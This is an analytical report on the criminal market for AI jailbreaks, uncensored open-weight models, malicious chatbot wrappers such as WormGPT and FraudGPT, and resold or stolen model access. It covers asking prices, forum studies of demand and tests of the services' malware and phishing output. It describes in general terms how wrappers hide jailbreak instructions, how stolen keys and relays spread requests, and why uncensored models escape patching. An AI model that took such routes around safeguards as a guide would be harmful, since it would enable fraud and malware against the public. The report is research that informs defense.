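# Who buys jailbreaks and jailbroken AI models, and what this means for defense priorities

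## What is sold: jailbreak prompts, uncensored models, wrappers and stolen accounts

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to give help its maker has trained or set it to refuse. Since 2023, sellers have offered jailbreaks on criminal forums, Telegram and ordinary websites. They also offer other ways to get the same help: models that rarely refuse, chatbots marketed for crime, and access to other people's accounts. A chatbot or similar tool sold for crime is a malicious AI service, whatever model it uses.

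Some of these sellers pitch to low-skill offenders, who commit crimes using tools and scripts they could not build themselves. Others would rather not sell to them. The seller of a service called Apex AI, whose Russian advertisement appears in Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), warned off anyone who expected a finished virus from a single prompt. Any gain to either kind of customer is called uplift, which means how much more that person can do with AI help than with other available means, such as a search engine or a ready-made kit.

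### How a mainstream model comes to refuse

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers of safeguards to keep users from getting forbidden help, starting with training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains its Claude models to decline harmful illegal requests and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content.

Classifiers are separate models, added on top of the trained model, that read prompts or answers and block or flag those in forbidden categories. They can block very broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when the company launched its model Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. A classifier can also add instructions that steer the answer, or cut the answer off while the main model is still writing it. Anthropic's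 *Handle streaming refusals* covers this last case for software developers.

The last layer of defense works at the account level. Anthropic looks for patterns across many conversations, issues warnings, closes accounts in severe cases and watches hacker forums for new methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes much the same combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and misuse spread over many requests.

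A jailbreak has to get past the model's safety training and any classifiers that check the question and the answer, and the user's account then has to pass review. A prompt can work in the morning and get the account banned by evening. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a field, so people can reuse and sell it.

These measures add friction (extra time, money and risk) but don't make misuse impossible. A blocked user may give up or may switch to another model, tool or human helper (substitution). Most of what the sellers offer is some kind of substitute.

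### The four products

The simplest product is a jailbreak prompt, which the buyer pastes into a mainstream model. The buyer pays for the model as usual and bears the risk of a ban. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for malicious AI services and found two cheap ones, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, that relied on jailbreak prompts. Each cost ten units of the in-house currency of Hack Forums, a large English-language site.

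A jailbreak prompt stops working when the model maker changes the training or the classifiers. Hosting and payment firms can't stop a buyer from using it once they have the text. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground, puts the life of a jailbreak at days to a week. Prompt sellers also compete with free alternatives. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forum members share prompt templates and tips, although the security firm has also seen more advertisements seeking to hire prompt engineers since January 2026.

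An uncensored model avoids the patching problem. It rarely refuses requests, either because its maker released it that way or because someone altered it later. It usually starts as an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it on their own machines. The buyer gets either software to run on their own computer or a login to a service, in which case the seller pays for the machines and recovers the cost through subscriptions.

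Luciferus, which a seller advertised on the Russian-language forum Exploit in August 2026, is of the second kind. The seller claimed that the model was proprietary. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos judged, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, Alibaba could not switch off the seller's copy. A web host could still take down the service, and the seller could disappear with the subscribers' money.

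Software on the buyer's own machine is even harder to disrupt. Trellix notes that with an edition of Apex AI that its seller described as self-hosted, no provider sees the traffic, there is no account to ban, and the copy keeps running if the seller vanishes. But a buyer able to run such software may not need a seller. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports finding 32 listings on three forums that named 61 uncensored models. In one listing, a skilled member shared a script and instructions for building a private criminal chatbot from models anyone can download.

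A wrapper is a website or bot that passes the customer's questions to someone else's model, usually with hidden instructions that jailbreak it. The customer gets a login and a chat window, and the seller pays the model's maker for each use unless the seller is using a stolen key. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two wrappers that the security company Cato Networks examined in 2025. One ran on xAI's Grok. A Cato researcher said xAI could in theory recognise the hidden instructions and revoke the seller's key. The seller would presumably then try again with another key. The second ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, which a seller can move to rented hardware where Mistral has no key to revoke.

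Wrappers also stop working for more ordinary reasons. Lin and colleagues found that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT went down when OpenAI retired two old models on 4 January 2024, without anyone having to track down the sellers. Two other services became unreachable when their hosting sites shut. But hosts often do nothing. An account on Poe, a chatbot platform owned by Quora, the question-and-answer site, displayed a sample of XXXGPT from July 2023 to March 2024 without interference.

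Payment firms have little control over any of these services because sellers commonly accept cryptocurrency. A commercial storefront platform that processes these payments could still close a seller's shop, but the WormGPT and XXXGPT shops were open in June 2024.

The fourth product is stolen access to a mainstream model through someone else's account, key or computing power. The security industry calls the theft "LLMjacking". Sellers may hand over a password, a session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in) or an API key (a string of characters that lets a program use the model at the key owner's expense). Some sellers instead run a relay that spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* traces the supply to fake sign-ups and the takeover of real accounts.

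Who pays depends on how the seller got access. If the account was stolen, its owner gets the bill. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone noticed. If the seller used fake sign-ups to collect free credit, the company that gave the credit takes the loss. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a relay named Poison Claude whose operators said they used the credits that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers. Access ends when the owner cancels the key, the credit runs out, or the model maker or cloud host closes the account. Companies that handle the seller's web traffic can also interfere. After Okta complained, Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, put a warning page in front of one of Poison Claude's addresses but declined to act on another.

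A stolen account gives access to the same model as a legitimate one, with the same training and classifiers, so a buyer with a forbidden request still needs a jailbreak. The buyer pays less and is less exposed to the consequences, since any ban falls on an account in someone else's name. CheapAI, a reseller that Trellix found, advertised only that it added no extra filters to those of the underlying models.

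### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT is the best-known name in this market, though the service lasted about six weeks. A forum member introduced it on 28 June 2023 as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026). It ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, and its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware code and phishing templates.

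The seller of WormGPT was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold data-stealing malware on Hack Forums. By the time of his August interview with Krebs on Security (2023), journalist Brian Krebs's site, he had begun to block requests about ransomware and financial crime. The product's Telegram channel described it as "uncensored, not blackhat" ("blackhat" is slang for criminal hacking). Days earlier, he had told a forum member that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. He closed the service on 8 August, after more than a hundred news outlets had covered it.

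The next day, a seller on the same forums offered Evil-GPT as a replacement for ten dollars. FraudGPT was already on sale, and had been advertised by 22 July according to the security firm LevelBlue. Lin and colleagues counted two listings for malicious AI services at the start of that summer's increase and twelve by the end of August.

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. They listed a "WormGPT 3.0" in 2024, and they also marketed both the Mixtral and Grok wrappers as WormGPT variants. Two websites on the open internet sold subscriptions under the name with no verifiable link to the original developer. WormGPT 4 followed in September 2025, with its own site and Telegram channel. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats the name as a generic label for unrestricted AI and says the modern versions share no code with the first. A count of "WormGPT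 users" therefore means little unless it specifies which product it covers.

Newer services no longer use the WormGPT name but still sell subscriptions. Apex AI appeared in April 2026, and another service, MessiahGPT, was advertised in July, according to Cybersecurity Dive. WormGPT's founder wanted the service to look legitimate while attracting criminals, and MessiahGPT's operator seems to want the same. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) contrasts the service's public site, which describes coding and security testing, with a forum post that offers help with crime.

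### Asking prices

The figures below come from advertisements. They record what sellers asked, which may differ from what anyone paid.

| Date of offer | Product | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | CodeGPT, MakerGPT (jailbreak prompts) | 10 forum tokens each | Lin and colleagues |
| June–July 2023 | WormGPT (open-weight model) | €60–100 a month | SOCRadar |
| July 2023 | FraudGPT (model unknown) | $90–200 a month | LevelBlue |
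| August 2023 | Evil-GPT (wrapper) | $10 once | Lin and colleagues |
| September 2025 | WormGPT 4 (model undisclosed) | $50 a month, $220 for life | Unit 42 |
| April 2026 | Apex AI (model undisclosed) | $100 a month | Trellix |
| July 2026 | Poison Claude (resold access) | 5–15% of the official price per unit of text | Okta |
| July–August 2026 | MessiahGPT (model unverified) | from $8 a month | Trellix |
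| August 2026 | Luciferus (probably an open-weight model) | $35–75 a month | Markovic |

Monthly prices look lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, but the comparison rests on a few offers that researchers noticed, and the products differ. Listed prices can also vary for the same product. The Luciferus website lists three tiers at about 37 percent less than the three in its forum advertisement. Krebs on Security reports a price of €500 to €5,000 for a WormGPT licence, which fits the yearly and private versions better than the monthly one.

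It is also hard to tell from a service's price what it is built on. Lin and colleagues suggest that services built on jailbreak prompts tend to cost less than those built on specially trained models, but their list includes a prompt-based service, XXXGPT, at $90 a month, the same price as FraudGPT. Free products probably limit what anyone can charge. KawaiiGPT, a malicious chatbot that Unit 42 tested, is free to download, and its researchers could set it up in under five minutes on most Linux systems. People who pay for something similar presumably want convenience or do not know about the free version.

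### Misusers, jailbreakers and buyers

Writing about this market often conflates people who misuse AI, people who jailbreak it, and people who pay for either. These groups overlap, but their members and sizes may differ.

Many people who misuse AI never jailbreak a model. Hughes and colleagues find that cybercriminals mostly adopt mainstream, legitimate products and rarely adopt tools made for crime. Rapid7 reports that criminals use AI to translate messages to victims, debug code and sort stolen data, among other tasks. A request to translate a polite email about an invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real, and a model will usually comply.

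Jailbreakers include hobbyists and people with a professional interest, such as outsiders who test Anthropic's defences under its bounty programme. Counts of jailbreak use are therefore easy to misread. Lin and colleagues identified 198 free public bots, on Poe and a similar platform, FlowGPT, that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages on request. On FlowGPT, these bots averaged a usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary bots. The researchers took the gap as a sign of alarming misuse, but they had tested the bots with their own requests for malware, and what other users asked for is unknown. The team had picked out candidate bots partly with a filter for sexual and other unsafe content, so many visitors may have come for that.

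Some buyers are researchers. Lin's team bought seven of its nine samples, and SOCRadar bought a WormGPT subscription. According to Unit 42 and Okta, many customers for resold access are developers who want a discount or people in China who cannot get American models directly. These customers may be breaking a contract or using stolen goods without asking the model for anything forbidden.

So a fraudster who translates emails with an ordinary ChatGPT account belongs only to the first group, as does someone who writes ransomware with a free uncensored model, which needs no jailbreak. A wrapper's customer pays for a jailbreak that somebody else wrote. Each record of the market covers a different set of these people. A company's list of banned accounts covers the misusers it detected on its own models, while a leaked customer file covers people who registered or paid, including some who were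 just curious and some who were cheated.

One count can't be converted into another with a fixed ratio, because the overlap changes with prices and safeguards. If a model maker blocks a popular free jailbreak, some people who used it may start paying for a wrapper, and sales would rise without any new offenders.

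## What posts on criminal forums show about demand

Sellers advertised many of the products described above on forums, where potential customers could reply. Researchers can therefore read what people ask for, offer to pay and complain about, but researchers seldom see a completed sale because buyers and sellers usually complete the deal in private messages.

### The Cambridge archive

Hughes and colleagues have done the most thorough study of this material. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's large archive of posts, which goes back over 15 years. It covers general hacking forums and sites for narrower trades, such as stolen accounts, video-game cheating and romance scams.

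The team searched for threads (an opening post and its replies) containing terms such as "GPT", "Claude" or "vibe coding" (getting an AI model to write software from plain-language instructions), and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They then dropped threads started before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads, the last from 10 December 2025.

That is far more than the number of threads about AI. The search list included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", so a long thread on another subject could match because of a single passing remark. The search was deliberately broad, and the results were narrowed afterwards.

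They did this partly with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics. The researchers judged 11 of these to be about AI and counted the threads in them month by month. Two of the researchers also read 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random across forums and dates, another 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 that a small open-weight model from OpenAI had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

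The flagged threads make up four-fifths of the reading sample, and about 80 percent of them were relevant. The model had also given each one a more specific label, such as whether AI had helped the user overcome a barrier, but those labels were almost always wrong and Hughes and colleagues did not rely on them. The flagged threads were longer than usual and mostly about coding. The researchers warn that these threads alone would be misleading, because the other two samples contained far more common uses of AI that the flagged threads missed entirely.

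The team later drew a second sample of 175,290 threads, which runs to 10 July 2026, and read 575 of them. This sample covers only seven more months than the first but has about 77,000 more threads, so the monthly rate over the added period is roughly four times the earlier one. Hughes and colleagues don't explain the jump. Some of it is probably due to more talk about AI, but the search words are so broad that the total is a poor measure of demand for jailbreaks.

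### Many requests, few reports of success

Through December 2025, the AI topics never contained more than 100 threads a month. A separate search found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any time. These are small numbers for such a large archive, though the first is an undercount because the topic model left out threads that did not fit into a group of at least ten. On six boards devoted to AI on one site, it left out 43.7 percent of the threads. If it missed the same share everywhere, a measured peak of 100 would mean an actual peak of about 180.

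The content of the threads is more informative than their number. Many people who posted about malicious AI services were asking for free access. Others speculated about the future of hacking, or pasted chats to show that a bot would discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Few said whether a service had helped them, and many who reviewed one did not find it particularly useful. Users reported that the code worked only when someone with expertise guided the model. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack or built working tools with these services.

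Requests for free access show curiosity but are weak evidence of a paying market. Some of the people asking would never pay. Others might pay for a product they trusted, but have good reason not to send money to a stranger for a chatbot that may not exist.

In a 2024 post, people claiming to have developed one of the best-known jailbroken AI services said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

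Talk about malicious AI services declined from early 2024, although developers kept advertising new ones until late that year. Users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead, and by the end of 2024 many were frustrated with that too. They complained that working methods were hard to find and soon failed, which suggests that safeguards were making jailbreaking harder. Some switched to open-weight models on their own machines, where old jailbreaks keep working, and put up with slower and weaker answers.

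The big change in 2026 was the mass use of an ordinary product, Claude, which forum users took up for coding from January, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it to write generic software that an illegal business needs, which takes no jailbreak. Beginners complained that they still could not get much out of it. Jailbreaking remained a major concern on the forums, and the methods became more elaborate.

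Scams also increased. The seller typically offered discounted Claude access or an upgrade that did not exist. Scammers presumably make these offers because many people want cheap access. Since scammers have nothing to sell, their advertisements inflate any count of sellers.

### What the users wanted to do

Most of the AI use that Hughes and colleagues saw was for money-making schemes that earn very little per page, message or victim and so must run at large scale. Users filled websites with AI-written text, pushed them up the search rankings and collected advertising revenue. When Google's own AI summaries began taking their visitors, they produced more pages. Some tried to get chatbots to recommend their brands. Others sold AI-written e-books or used AI to write marketing copy for dubious cryptocurrencies. Users also wanted social media bots that behaved more like people, so that platforms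 would not detect them.

Some romance scammers wanted AI to help them hold more conversations at once, while others wanted cloned voices and faked video to be more convincing to a few victims. They also wanted help getting fake accounts through identity checks. People who pose as someone else to sell sexual chat and images used the same techniques. One user described answering customers in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, making deepfake video calls.

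There was also a trade in fake nude images of real people. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a picture and $75 for 90.

Mainstream models can meet much of the criminal demand for AI on these forums without a jailbreak. They will write website filler, marketing copy and many of a romance scammer's messages. But most mainstream companies try to block sexual images of real people, so a customer who wants those has to find a jailbreak, an uncensored model or a seller who has one.

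Hughes and colleagues saw little practical discussion of using deepfakes to defraud companies. They think this work goes on in more professional groups, which their data does not cover.

### A smaller study that reached vetted forums

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers far fewer threads but includes forums that screen their members. The data came from Flare, which monitors criminal sites for clients and employs Paquette. The researchers asked Flare's AI search tool how people were discussing AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After checking summaries for relevance, they kept 163, with messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Nearly half of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting.

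The study deliberately excludes threads about making pornographic or non-consensual images, which it treats as peripheral to its question. It also excludes threads about automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. It therefore omits one of the clearest sources of demand for jailbroken models in the Cambridge data.

When passages in the remaining threads were coded by theme, 16.4 percent of the coded material was about specific malicious AI services and their performance, and 12.8 percent was about ways to jailbreak mainstream models. Participants named 27 malicious services, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up most often among them, in 13 threads, nearly two years after the original service closed, while ChatGPT appeared in 32 threads.

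Many of the would-be customers sounded wary. One asked whether anybody had tried FraudGPT, and another doubted that GhostGPT, a service in the news, existed. When a third was looking for "DarkGPT", another member replied that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. Experienced members also worried that a criminal chatbot might log their questions or take data they had stolen from others.

A few people offered money. One offered $120 an hour for help choosing and setting up AI tools for illegal questions, and two people volunteered. Another offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Such posts are much better evidence of demand than requests for a free login, but they were rare. In the coded material, offers to build custom AI systems outnumbered project leaders' requests for such work by about five to one.

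Dupont and colleagues also rated the technical level of each thread as low (about 40 percent), medium (28 percent) or high (32 percent). Interest in AI clearly extends beyond low-skill offenders, although the sample leans towards elite forums and one expert could raise the rating of a thread full of novices. They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, and that only a small core had real expertise.

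Forum members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Some posters may not be criminals, since police and security firms run undercover accounts that have to post regularly to look genuine.

### Why security firms report a boom

Several security firms describe a much larger and faster-growing market. KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025), Flashpoint (2026) and Halcyon, which specialises in ransomware, all rely on counts of mentions. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser presented its figures in a talk covered by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a further count for the first half of 2026.

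| Firm | What it counted | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | Mentions of malicious AI tools | 2024 | up 200% | KELA |
| KELA | Discussions of jailbreaking | 2024, compared with 2023 | up 52% | KELA |
| Flashpoint | AI-related illicit mentions | November to December 2025 | 362,000 to over 6 million | Flashpoint |
| Halcyon | Posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools | December to February | 38 to 1,486 | Muncaster |
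| Flashpoint | Posts discussing or advertising AI for crime | January to June 2026 | over 22 million | Flashpoint |

The count alone does not establish that the underground market is growing, which KELA took its figures as a sign of, or that criminals are moving rapidly from experiments to working systems, which Flashpoint said its December jump signalled.

A mention is usually a post or message that contains a word on a list. The writer may be a buyer, but may equally be a seller, someone sharing a news story, or someone warning that the product is a scam. Hughes and colleagues also found members using chatbots to mass-produce posts and build up their reputations, which irritated other members.

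One person can also produce many mentions. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, and found that 8.8 percent of users had written 48.4 percent of the content. Kaiser described services that run a website, a forum thread, a Telegram channel and an automated Telegram sales bot at the same time, so that if one goes down, the others can replace it. A firm monitoring all of these could count one product several times and might never count a customer who buys from the bot without posting.

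Percentages can also make a small market look large. Halcyon's rise of more than 3,800 percent started from 38 posts. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found that monthly mentions of AI rose twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.4 to 29.1. Yet over eight years, AI terms appeared in just 0.30 percent of posts and comments, and names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT accounted for 109 matches. Most of the discussion was in the hacking community. The two communities concerned with attacking banks and laundering money had eight AI-related posts and comments between them. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but that word seems too strong for a topic that peaked at 1.04 percent of content.

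Flashpoint's sixteenfold jump in December is more likely to have come from a new source, a broader search or a burst of automated spam than from criminals becoming sixteen times more interested in AI within a month. The 22 million posts in the next six months average about 3.7 million a month, well below the December peak. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* attributes to Flashpoint a total of 1.5 billion illicit discussions of AI in 2025 and a peak month of about 6 million. Twelve months at that peak would total only 72 million, so the two figures must count different things.

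KELA's count also seems to conflict with the Cambridge finding that talk of malicious AI services fell from early 2024. Both could be right, since the two teams watched different sites. WormGPT and its imitators also only appeared in mid-2023, so a full year of talk in 2024 could easily exceed the 2023 total even if it was declining month by month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* puts KELA's rise at 219 percent, a minor discrepancy that makes it harder to know exactly what KELA measured.

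These firms have an interest in the answer because they sell monitoring and protection against the threats they count. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence*, a page promoting its intelligence service, advertises the company's analysis of more than 2.6 million AI-related posts. Dupont and colleagues criticise the security industry for marketing through fear, and Hughes and colleagues point out that vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. The academics have their own leanings. Hughes and colleagues call their paper a critical one and are openly scornful of AI hype.

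Firms with a commercial interest can still make accurate observations, and those that describe the posts themselves report findings much closer to the academics'. Rapid7 says that demand is real but calls the market volatile and full of hype, with free tools and stolen access still the default at the cheap end. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes people who mainly want access to existing models and increasingly choose uncensored open-weight ones because they are predictable. Sophos found sellers labeling established hacking tools as AI, but did not verify the sellers' claims about what the products could do.

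Sources still disagree somewhat about how much practical knowledge forum members share. Hughes and colleagues saw members exchange jailbreaks but do very little joint work on other prompts. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel says forums regularly feature comparisons of models, jailbreak techniques and strategies for writing prompts. Walton may be watching different forums from the Cambridge team, or they may be describing similar amounts of sharing differently.

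### Hiring someone who knows AI

Some criminals post on forums to hire a specialist instead of buying a chatbot. In 2026, Sophos noticed an increase in these posts, including some from people already known for recruiting programmers and social engineers (people who trick victims into giving up information or access). ReliaQuest found requests for an AI call centre, face-swapping software and help with adapting language models. Several of these requests drew multiple offers.

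The asking prices suggest a different kind of customer from the one who wants WormGPT for free. One developer, who claimed two years of AI work, advertised complete systems for $1,500 to more than $8,000, while a subscription to a WormGPT copycat cost $15 or $50 a month. Anyone who pays thousands for a call centre presumably has a fraud operation that will use it. These customers are buying mostly labour and software, and a jailbreak may be a small part of the job or unnecessary.

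ReliaQuest calls this an emerging labour market. The posts show that some criminals expect AI to make them money, but not how many jobs were filled or whether the systems worked.

### The argument from a missing market

Hughes and colleagues support their sceptical conclusion by pointing to a market they did not find. When difficult hacking tools first went on sale, other people earned money by helping customers set them up, and sellers later bundled the tool and the help into a single service. If AI had greatly improved criminals' results, Hughes and colleagues would expect a similar market of guides, adaptations and set-up services. On the low-level forums they studied, they found no such market for using AI to run servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out stolen money. They also found no serious malware for sale with AI built into it.

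The argument is somewhat persuasive because the archive includes long discussions of AI methods that people found useful, such as AI-written websites and romance scams. Someone who could prove that AI had made them a better hacker would also have gained status and customers by saying so.

But a fall in discussion can't by itself show that a tool failed. Hughes and colleagues link the decline in talk about malicious AI services to disappointment, but when talk about automated article writing declined, they suggested that the methods had matured and people no longer needed to discuss them. They reasonably distinguish the two cases by what the posts said.

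A more serious difficulty is that if an ordinary subscription is enough for a task, criminals can benefit from AI without anyone on a forum having something to sell. In the Cambridge data, some users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, and others generally told them to use the mainstream AI companies' own tools. The Cambridge study attributes the lack of a local market for such bots to this advice. The same could be true of other tasks.

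Capable users may also no longer need forums. Flashpoint reports that more individuals now run automated tools on their own machines and rely less on public underground networks to find or build them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), Flashpoint found that much of the tooling had disappeared from public view and that criminals were hosting uncensored models privately. If so, forum posts are a poor guide to what these users do, which would limit Flashpoint's counts as much as the Cambridge study.

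Parts of a secondary market have also become visible. Dupont and colleagues found developers in 2025 offering to host models for customers and build automated callers. Hughes and colleagues report that AI skills are "heavily in demand" in their 2026 sample, with people both requesting and advertising them. This evidence weakens the argument as it applies to 2026, although a market in AI skills can grow on expectations before anyone has much success.

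The argument from the absence of a public market is strongest for novices up to the end of 2025. Novices depend on other people's guides and would be the natural customers for a set-up service. If malicious AI services had turned many of them into competent attackers, some of that trade would very likely have appeared on open forums. The argument is much weaker for skilled groups, because they can build what they need in private.

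Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only forums anyone can join, so they missed invitation-only groups and people who communicate only in private. They also acknowledge that these communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. There is some evidence that sellers have. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026), which covers October, found that Telegram was the dominant source of AI service advertisements. Part of the decline in forum talk since early 2024 could therefore reflect a move to other platforms. Hughes and colleagues reply that forums are still large, active markets, and that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have reached them.

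The threads that Dupont and colleagues studied offer a partial check, because many came from vetted forums and still contained plenty of scepticism. But the study did not sample Telegram, and its data ends in July 2025, before the rise in hiring posts that Sophos describes.

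## What researchers found when they bought and tested the services

Few forum members who discussed malicious AI services said whether the products had helped them, so several research teams bought or tried the services themselves. Lin and colleagues did the first systematic study of this kind in 2023. Security firms have since tested services too, usually one or two at a time.

### How the 2023 study found its services

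Lin's team searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings, dated from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to flag likely candidates, which they then checked by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious AI service, and these came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

That is about 0.2 percent of the listings, but it doesn't measure AI's share of the underground market, because the pool contained only listings that matched the search terms.

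The paper's headline figure of 212 includes only 14 services for sale. The other 198 are free bots on Poe and FlowGPT. A bot counted if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three tries, which is a low bar.

The team paid for ten of the 14 services but received only seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the money and delivered nothing, so the test results don't include WormGPT. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the service could do, and refused to sell. The team got two more services as free samples, for nine in total.

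In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services the team had obtained still worked.

### Most of the services ran on OpenAI's models

To identify the model behind each service, the researchers read the service's source code, checked its hosting page or watched the data it exchanged with its server. This evidence was inconclusive for three services, so they trained a program to recognise which of six candidate models had written an answer. The program was about 87 percent accurate in tests.

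The researchers found eight models across the services and free bots. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and two were uncensored open-weight models. Of the 198 free bots, 174 used GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT.

In 2023, eight of the nine services resold access to OpenAI's models. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT used older models that answered without a jailbreak, and five others used GPT-3.5, usually with a jailbreak. According to Lin and colleagues' slides for the paper, only FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model.

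The team also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Three came from paid services, 127 were openly displayed by free bots, and the researchers extracted the other 52 from bots that hid them. The paid products offered little that was unique. Malicious code from the services was generally more similar to code the team got with free public jailbreaks than to code from rival services. In one case, a service's program was identical to one produced with a free jailbreak except for the comments.

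Finding a free jailbreak that worked took some effort. The researchers started with 744 public jailbreaks, and only 96 still got malicious code out of GPT-3.5. Some customers may have been paying to avoid that search.

### How good the output was

The researchers tested the nine services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements (21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing sites). They made each request three times. Sellers presumably advertise what their product does well, so these requests should have made the services look better than they are.

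Each answer had to pass several tests in order. It first had to be in the right format, such as a block of code or an email. Programs then had to compile, meaning a computer could translate them into runnable form without errors. Emails had to score 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog Index, a measure of how hard a text is to read, and websites had to display in a browser. Finally, programs and websites had to escape detection by VirusTotal, which checks files and sites with many security products, and emails had to get past a spam filter called OOPSpam.

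The table gives the share of all answers that cleared every hurdle, as measured by Lin and colleagues.

| Service | Asking price | Malicious code | Phishing emails | Phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
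| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| Free bots on Poe (average) | free | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| Free bots on FlowGPT (average) | free | 29% | 4% | 20% |

Higher-priced services were not reliably better. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, matched or beat BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, in all three categories. The average free bot wrote better code than five of the nine services. The scores for emails and sites are rough because each is based on about 15 answers. EscapeGPT's perfect score for sites may therefore be partly luck. WolfGPT did best on emails largely because its emails were short and so contained fewer suspicious words for the spam filter to count.

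A high score doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. Two security professionals examined 30 programs and 30 sites that had passed every check, and found that four of the programs and three of the sites were harmless. The rest contained malicious functions. But when the researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws, none of the 22 that compiled worked. Many just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. The services did slightly better against deliberately vulnerable training software, where seven of 39 programs succeeded.

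The phishing was also unconvincing. The team showed a mixture of real and fraudulent emails and websites to 83 people recruited online. Participants recognised 78 percent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The participants were primed to look for fraud, and they also mistook roughly two in five genuine emails for phishing. They couldn't see sender addresses or web addresses, which often give a scam away. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the services produced more convincing phishing than criminals already had.

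All of these results are for models from 2023 or earlier, and a wrapper around a current model could do much better. The scores are now mainly useful as evidence about the sellers, who charged up to $150 for products that often failed on their own advertised examples.

### How many uncensored models there are

FreedomGPT was the only open-weight product among the nine services, but many people use uncensored models without buying a service. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by three researchers from Lin's team and a new colleague, covers uncensored models. It focuses on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, which held more than 700,000 of them in June 2024.

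There are far too many models to install and question one by one, so the researchers looked at what each was made from. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on data with all the refusals removed, will probably be uncensored too. The team gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and traced the models and datasets each one came from. They then trained a program on 2,436 models they had already sorted as censored or uncensored. It classified 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

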